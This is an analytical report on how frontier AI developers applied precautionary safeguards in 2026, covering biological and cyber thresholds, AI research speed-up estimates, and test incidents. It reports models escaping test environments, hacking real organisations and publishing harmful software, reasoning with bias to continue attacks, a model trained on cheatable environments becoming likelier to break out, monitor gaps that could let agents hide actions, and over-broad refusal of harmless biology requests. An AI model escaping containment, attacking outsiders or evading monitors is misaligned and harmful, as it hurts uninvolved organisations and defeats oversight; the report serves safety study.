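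The best later evidence on models of that generation is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit to novices but could not rule out a doubling of their success. On that evidence, the caution may have been unnecessary in 2025, but it seems more justified as preparation for later models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. Before then, the company had relied on being unable to rule this out, and it had already been running the safeguards for more than a year.

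### From High to Critical in cyber

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more demanding than the label "High" may suggest. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

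On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High. The system card again said that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence but could not rule the capability out. The company monitored use for signs of attacks and set up a programme to give trusted security professionals wider access. Later evidence has not settled whether this model was High, but the question soon stopped being hypothetical for OpenAI's models, since in July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

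On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said the model had reached Critical. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

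The precaution here lasted 25 days before OpenAI replaced it with a definite finding. That makes Astra the clearest case of the four in which caution proved right, although OpenAI made both judgements itself. Some outside evidence came later from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These rates do not measure the Critical threshold directly, because they depend on how inclined a model is to attack as well as on its skill.

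Astra also differed from the earlier cases because its safeguards began during development. Blocking users' requests does not reduce the risk from a model that the developer's own staff and agents are already running. OpenAI therefore had to act on a suspicion when it had less evidence than it would have at release and stood to lose more of its own work.

### The zone of ambiguity

When it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic reported that a model could spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous, although it had expected tests to separate the two. In biology, quick tests could no longer show that models were safe, but high scores did not prove that they were dangerous either, and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question.

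Anthropic's new policy gives less weight to whether a model crosses a threshold and more to an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That was the first model Anthropic assessed under the policy. When a model's status is in doubt, Anthropic can now conclude that the model is probably under the threshold, state its uncertainty, and choose the safeguards separately, rather than automatically treating the model as over.

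This lets the company fit its precautions to the evidence. For example, it could protect against help with biology without adding every measure that a crossed threshold would require. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer work out from the test results what the company has to do.

### Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5, which has weaker ones. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel ones.

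Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions says the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic still widened the safeguards for Fable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent the user to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, which it again judged to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

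Anthropic keeps its models below the line because of what they still do badly. For Mythos Preview, hugobowne's *Overview* lists weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, sorting good hypotheses from bad, and knowing how far to trust its own ideas. The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes similar faults. In a review of that card, Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a project about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

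The two figures support different conclusions, because the model saved far more expert time than its predecessor but its plans remained poor. The teams also had operational problems, which the card attributes partly to the products and tools around the model, so a better setup might have produced a better plan.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have put it above, and he doubts that the method would detect a model that does cross. The definition of the threshold makes a crossing harder to show. A developer would need evidence about almost every step towards a new weapon, and it cannot ethically test the whole sequence, whereas one step that the model does badly is enough to conclude that it has not crossed. Even an honest assessor will therefore tend to find that the model is below the threshold.

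Intermediate warning levels would reduce this bias. The developer would choose several steps that now hold attackers back, and decide in advance which extra safeguard to add when the measured improvement in any of them reaches a set level. It would use measures it can collect, such as the expert time saved or how often a person has to correct the model. If Anthropic had set a level at 10 working days saved, Opus 5.5 would have been under it and Mythos 5.2 over. The company would then have had to add the agreed safeguard or explain why the result did not justify it, even though feasibility was still at 3 out of 10.

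Choosing 10 days would take judgement, and setting the number too low would trigger safeguards for models that merely save biologists time. But other people could argue about it before the test, when nobody knows which number would suit the company.

### A speed-up of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

The dispute over Mythos 5.2 and AI research is unusual because it involves a numerical threshold and several estimates close to it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this.

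Doubling progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff 4 times more productive would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.75. Staff surveys are a weak guide for this reason, and also because people may misjudge their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimated an average gain of about 12 times, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

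METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

METR then spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November, four days before Mythos 5.2. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another to the scores of its later models. The second line rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking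 all its evidence together, METR estimated the speed-up at around 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | none reported |
| METR, benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 | none reported |
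| Toby Ord, allowing for a single jump | about 1.4 | none reported |

According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company said the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers, and that using it internally had not doubled the overall rate of progress. METR, which had tested an early version, also thought full automation unlikely.

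Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own figures do not support the second claim. He notes that when the company refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. If the rule is to treat a model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise, a chance of roughly one in three is far too high to clear the model.

A safety margin would have made the decision easier. Suppose Anthropic had wanted no more than a 5% chance that the true speed-up was above 2, and that the errors are roughly lognormal. The interval from 1.62 to 2.28 then implies a standard deviation of

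ln(2.28 ÷ 1.62) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.087

in the natural logarithm. The estimate would have to stay below 2 ÷ e^(1.645 × 0.087), or about 1.73. With METR's wider interval, the limit would be about 1.54. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model. That was already over the second limit. None of this allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of research progress.

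#### Is it the models that cause the speed-up?

Anthropic's best defence is that AI did not cause all of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.72 times. On this calculation, Anthropic's statement in the system card that its models have not doubled progress is true. But the defence fails for the policy's threshold, which requires automation to explain only a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

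The estimate also concerns a trend across several models, some of them unreleased. Mowshowitz believes that the latest model in METR's data was a later internal one and that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the model before it, though he calls the two reasonably close in capability. He also thinks Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it under the threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* confirms that the company deliberately limited some AI research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic did not want to help its customers speed up AI development elsewhere. Either way, weakening the released model does not slow research that uses a stronger internal one.

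There are also reasons to think 1.9 is too high. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for this. METR got the same figure when it included other developers' models, and its different analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had previously described the change as a jump, but the Mythos 5.2 card reversed this because a lasting change in slope fitted the scores better after newer models were added.

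The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were what Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main evidence. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a reader unconvinced by the index has to trust METR about the rest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

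#### What "less than 2" left out

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave less warning than the private one. It said the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, while the private version, which METR read, said it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator was 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

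METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thought they had crossed it by the autumn.

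On 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing is consistent with the system card, since expectations count under the policy and the card covered only one model. But the card's "no" is now less important, because the danger comes from the pace of the whole company's research, which a verdict on one released model does not measure.

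The decision is a useful precaution because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had missed an acceleration this way. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check the company's forecasts, because it has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

It is also unclear what will follow. The policy includes plans to record all critical AI development work and search the records for threats from staff and from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. In biology, the main drawbacks of a precaution are irritated users and lost sales. In AI research, serious precautions could slow the work on which Anthropic competes, which gives it a stronger motive to wait for better evidence.

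### The price of blocking too much

Blocking harmless requests is the most visible drawback of caution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of real requests and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%.

An average over all users can hide a large loss for a few. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 requests concern biology. Refusing an additional 0.38% of requests means refusing 38 more, and if all of them are among those 50, biologists lose about three-quarters of their answers while other users are unaffected. Fable's safeguards cover much more than the early classifiers did, and according to Help Net Security they block most biology research tasks.

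According to the same article, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two categories account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the earlier ones were in cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old. If that is right and people were making similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection. The figures come from the company, and because they are relative, they don't measure what share of harmless requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

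A blocked user still gets an answer, from Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos. These options reduce the loss from blocking but do not remove it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 found security flaws in its scans at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. A small software project without access to Mythos has to use a weaker model, although it may need the help more than Mozilla does. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has counted the company's very aggressive biology filtering among its costly choices for safety.

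### When should the safeguards come off?

A default that begins when evidence is missing can last indefinitely, because evidence is nearly always missing. When Anthropic applied its protections to Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It did not say what result would justify that, so critics can fairly call such a default arbitrary. The same objection applies to CB-2, because nobody outside the company knows what result would lead to the stronger classification.

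A developer can defend a default without knowing exactly how capable a model is. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm it would then do, *e* the share of that harm which the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth having whenever *p* is above 2%. For a catastrophe the acceptable *p* is very low, so being unable to rule out a capability can be reason enough to act. The developer could end the precaution if new evidence brought *p* below 2%, or if the safeguards turned out to prevent much less harm or cost much more than it had assumed.

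Nobody can put reliable numbers on all four quantities, but a developer could still say which findings would change its mind. For biology, it might require a laboratory trial that uses the best available prompting and tools and whose interval lies wholly below the threshold. The interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues lay wholly below a threefold threshold, but the trial tested models that their developers had since replaced. Its result could not justify relaxing the safeguards on the newer models, even if it would have done so for the old ones.

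The fall in blocking between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests a more practical way to relax a precaution. Anthropic kept the safeguards but made them more precise, which required evidence about the classifiers, not about whether the model had crossed CB-2. This may become the usual approach if models keep exceeding what their tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

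## Cyber tests stopped because they caused harm, 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations after seeing signs that its models had reached the internet and real organisations during some of them. OpenAI suspended some of its own work that summer and more in September. For a time, both companies went without some of the tests they use to judge their models, because running them had harmed outsiders who never agreed to take part.

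### How the tests came to a stop

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI later traced the activity mainly to a research model it had not intended to release.

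The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the search on 23 July and halted the tests the same day. Among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online, it found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and neither company knew that the environments had a working internet connection. In four of the six runs, a model attacked the same organisation. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

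In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts in its first scan. It found those transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, about seven months after the breach. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations gave no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The incident Anthropic missed is a reason to wait for METR's promised, more detailed update before relying on that result.

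On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Closing an accidental connection would therefore not have prevented this incident.

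On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cyber evaluations were running again. It had stopped internal tests only briefly, but outside partners had waited longer to test unreleased models. It gave no exact date for either restart.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and got limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and running any evaluation in which they used tools, which includes most realistic cyber tests. The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, quoted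 in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that on 1 October it resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its staff could run the models again. It did not mention evaluations separately, but they depend on running the models, so they could presumably restart then too.

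### Why cyber tests are dangerous by design

A developer has to remove a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, but the models in those tests ran without them. Developers also run most of these tests before release, when they know least about the model.

The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information by any method it can find. A model that gives up scores nothing, so the exercise favours persistence and creative ways around obstacles. The runs that went wrong lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The prompts specified that the models had no internet access but did not specify which systems were off limits.

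A broken exercise makes this worse. In two of the incidents from the first search, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and went looking elsewhere. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. If any of these exercises had no working solution, the model could not have won by staying within it.

Training can strengthen the same tendency. Anthropic's August post describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that flaws it had failed to remove from its ordinary training contributed to the real incidents, but does not think they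 were the only cause.

The number of runs also matters. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in 20,000 runs would be

1 − e^(−20,000 ÷ 23,500) ≈ 57%.

The risk varies widely between runs. All the incidents came from evaluations by one partner, and four of the six runs repeated the same exercise. The risk per run is far higher in a faulty test than in a properly sealed one, so a developer could lower the average risk by adding thousands of safe runs without making the faulty test any safer.

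#### Was it the wiring or the model?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. If Anthropic was right, sealing the environments would solve most of the problem.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they acted differently. When it was clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way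 let them continue.

The reruns also weakened an encouraging finding from July. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers reran that model, it continued the attack in most cases, so the earlier stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as a permitted one. It was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

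Both diagnoses are partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But the incident at the UK institute shows that a model can also exceed its task when it is deliberately given internet access, and better isolation cannot prevent this in a test that requires a connection.

### What the companies decided without the results

The companies stopped different combinations of training and testing.

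| Pause | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models stopped for several weeks | All cyber evaluations stopped, the internal ones briefly |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks; the largest planned run still on hold | Smaller-scale evaluations continued |
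| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Stopped for the most capable models | Evaluations with tool use stopped for the same models |

Stopping a test matters less if the model also stops changing. During OpenAI's September pause, no new training could make earlier results outdated, although people could still have found better ways to use the models. In August, OpenAI kept running evaluations while it held back its largest training run, so it could learn about its models before making them stronger. This order is safer, provided the evaluations are contained.

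Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests but only some of its training. The external tests were stopped for at most 39 days, from 23 July to 31 August, and the internal tests resumed sooner. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that effective scale was growing 35-fold a year. At that rate, leading models would advance by a factor of 35^(39/365), or about 1.5, in 39 days. The old sixfold buffer could have covered this advance if the last tests were recent. The actual advance was probably smaller because Anthropic had paused part of its training.

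Mills and Sabin note that Anthropic had earlier argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as developers followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic said it needed the training pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

#### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, a day after halting its cyber evaluations. It did not say in its posts of 30 July and 31 August whether the halt had interrupted any test of Opus 5 or moved one offline. The company regularly runs these evaluations before a release, so it may well have finished them before the halt. The dates alone don't show that it released the model with a cyber result missing.

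One relevant test was missing because nobody had thought of it. Anthropic says it had never used a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It identified the first three incidents on the day Opus 5 came out, and only afterwards built simulations that recreated parts of them. In one of these simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

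Anthropic published these figures nearly seven weeks after it released Opus 5. They might not have changed the decision to release the model, because customers use it with safeguards and seldom instruct it to carry out a cyberattack. But the company's ordinary pre-release tests had not shown that any of its models would misbehave this severely, and a list of completed tests would not have revealed that gap.

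#### From "very low" to "low"

On 14 August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty and thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

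Losing confidence in tests can justify a higher risk rating even when the best estimate has hardly moved. Suppose assessors' middle estimate of a risk is 1 in 10,000, and they are 95% sure that the risk is below 3 in 10,000. They then lose confidence in some of their tests. Their middle estimate stays the same, but the level they are 95% sure the risk is below rises to 10 in 10,000. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, their mean estimate rises from about 1.25 to 2.7 in 10,000. The risk they should plan for has more than doubled, although they have found no new danger. Anyone who plans for the upper limit instead of the mean has to allow for a larger increase.

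The higher rating is therefore a margin for weak evidence, but the one-word change doesn't show how large the margin is or which missing result would reverse the rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes similar effects elsewhere in the report. Anthropic kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer distinguished between strong models. Its rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. A developer that relies on safeguards because a test is missing has to keep checking that the safeguards are running.

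The incidents are likely to matter more to the next rating than to the August one. The August assessment covers a period that ended eight days before Anthropic began its search. In September, the company said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such misbehaviour could be.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) independently checked the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working from a company's own report can judge whether its evidence supports the rating, but they are unlikely to find a breach that the company missed.

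METR has much wider access for its investigation of the incidents. Under an agreement announced in September, it can examine transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

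### The conditions for restarting

Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied mostly on one protection, the configuration of the test environment. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests ended.

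Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of conditions, which it says it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the environment and tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second isolated environment.
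- The testers confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are permitted. It instructs the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the test is running. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

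Most of these conditions correspond to a known failure. The instruction about the internet is a small change, but it matters because the old prompts falsely told the model it was offline, which gave it a reason to dismiss evidence that it was online. An instruction still applies if the testers are wrong about the connection.

Escaping from a test environment is itself a dangerous capability, so the second condition adds another risky test before the main one. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale during its September pause, when it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. It had already cut most internet connections but kept some services for tasks such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet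 access in almost every one of these services. The company said that none of the routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. It now requires such a search as part of the argument that a training or evaluation run can proceed securely.

That argument depends on the monitors, which have had weaknesses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's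 reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, as the model had.

Monitoring also changes what a test measures. Suppose a model completes 100 of 1,000 runs within the permitted scope, and the monitor stops another 30 as the model leaves that scope. If testers count the stopped runs as failures, the success rate is 10%. If all 30 would have succeeded, the rate would be 13%. Testers can't know the true rate, so they should report both figures and compare the higher one with the threshold. Limits in the prompt have a similar effect, since a real attacker would not impose them.

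### Realism against containment

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic by removing live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. The models instead use what the company calls an "offline world" of saved web pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that this includes simulated internet environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's conditions include an explicit exception. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will consider with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

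The accidental breaches show what an offline test would have missed. The models got into real organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and at least two of the organisations did not notice. In a simulation, the designers decide how strong the passwords are and how alert the defenders will be, so a model's success rate depends partly on how well they guessed. Real services also have obstacles that designers may forget to include, so offline results can overstate or understate a model's capability.

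Offline tests are an even weaker guide to how a model behaves when it knows its actions are real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. A 30% rate of harmful actions could mean that the models would act recklessly on the real internet, or that they correctly recognised a harmless exercise, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. The comparison between models is somewhat more useful because they all faced the same simulation, but newer models could have scored better because they were less ready to conclude that it was a simulation.

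The main argument against live access is that other people bear the risk. The volunteers in the TGN1412 trial had at least agreed to receive the drug, but the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did not know a test was under way. Testers also cannot limit the damage in advance, as a drug company can by giving a smaller dose, because anyone might install harmful software once a model has published it.

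Complete isolation is also expensive. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questions whether the extra security would be worth it. OpenAI chose a less strict measure, which restricts what the models can reach but leaves its data centres connected. The article also mentions an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who considers isolating models a harder problem than outsiders suppose, but a solvable one.

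There is a strong case for starting capability tests offline. If a model completes a difficult attack in a realistic simulation, the developer knows that the model needs strong safeguards and would learn little more by repeating the attack on the internet. Realism matters more when the model fails, because the simulation may have lacked something that a real attacker would have. The developer can then improve the simulation or test against real systems whose owners have agreed to it. If neither is possible, the developer should treat the failure as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

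A successful offline test is less conclusive about behaviour, since the model may have acted as it did because it recognised the simulation. Simulations can still give useful warnings, as the UK institute's tests of Astra did. But harmless offline runs, however many, cannot show directly that a model would stop when it reached a real system, and the tests that could show this put real systems at risk.

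OpenAI says it will keep live internet access out of frontier training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not said what improvement would be enough.

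## Judging an untested capability from tested ones

Anthropic tests its models much more thoroughly for help with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 list no tests for radiological or nuclear weapons. Judging those other dangers from the biology results, or from a score for general ability, is called cross-category extrapolation. Whether it is safe depends on how closely a model's abilities rise and fall together.

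### What the system cards leave out

The imbalance goes back at least to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's system card for that model has a section on all four kinds of weapon, but its scenarios focus on biology. A published summary of the section lists ten evaluations. Eight concern biology, and the other two are rounds of red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

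Anthropic did more chemistry testing a year later. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had chemistry experts red-team the model and ran a trial with ten PhD chemists, seven with the model and three with only the internet. For biology, it ran both kinds of test plus a 16-hour team exercise and five automated tests.

The chemistry experts rated the model's help at or near specialist level, which was higher than the median rating in biology. They and the chemists in the trial also noticed mistakes in arithmetic and molecular notation. If Anthropic had skipped the chemistry tests and assumed the model was weaker in chemistry than in biology, it would have underestimated the danger. The comparison is rough because the ratings are opinions and chemists may grade differently from biologists.

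In July 2026 Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming of Opus 5, and all five of its automated weapons tests covered biology. It said it may skip costly tests of models that do not advance the frontier, because such tests are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment". It gave no separate reason for chemistry, but said that it monitors for chemical risks and blocks high-priority chemical weapons content that has no peaceful use. The model's system card also lists an organic chemistry benchmark, which might serve as a proxy test, but Anthropic does not mention it when discussing chemical risk.

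The explanation works well for known weapons. Anthropic already treated Opus 5 as able to help people with basic training make them and had the matching safeguards in place, so a worse chemistry result would probably have changed little. A result could have mattered more for novel weapons, because Anthropic had said its judgement that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. Clearing Opus 5 in chemistry requires assuming both that it is no better than Mythos 5 and that automated biology tests are enough to show this.

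### One factor behind many scores
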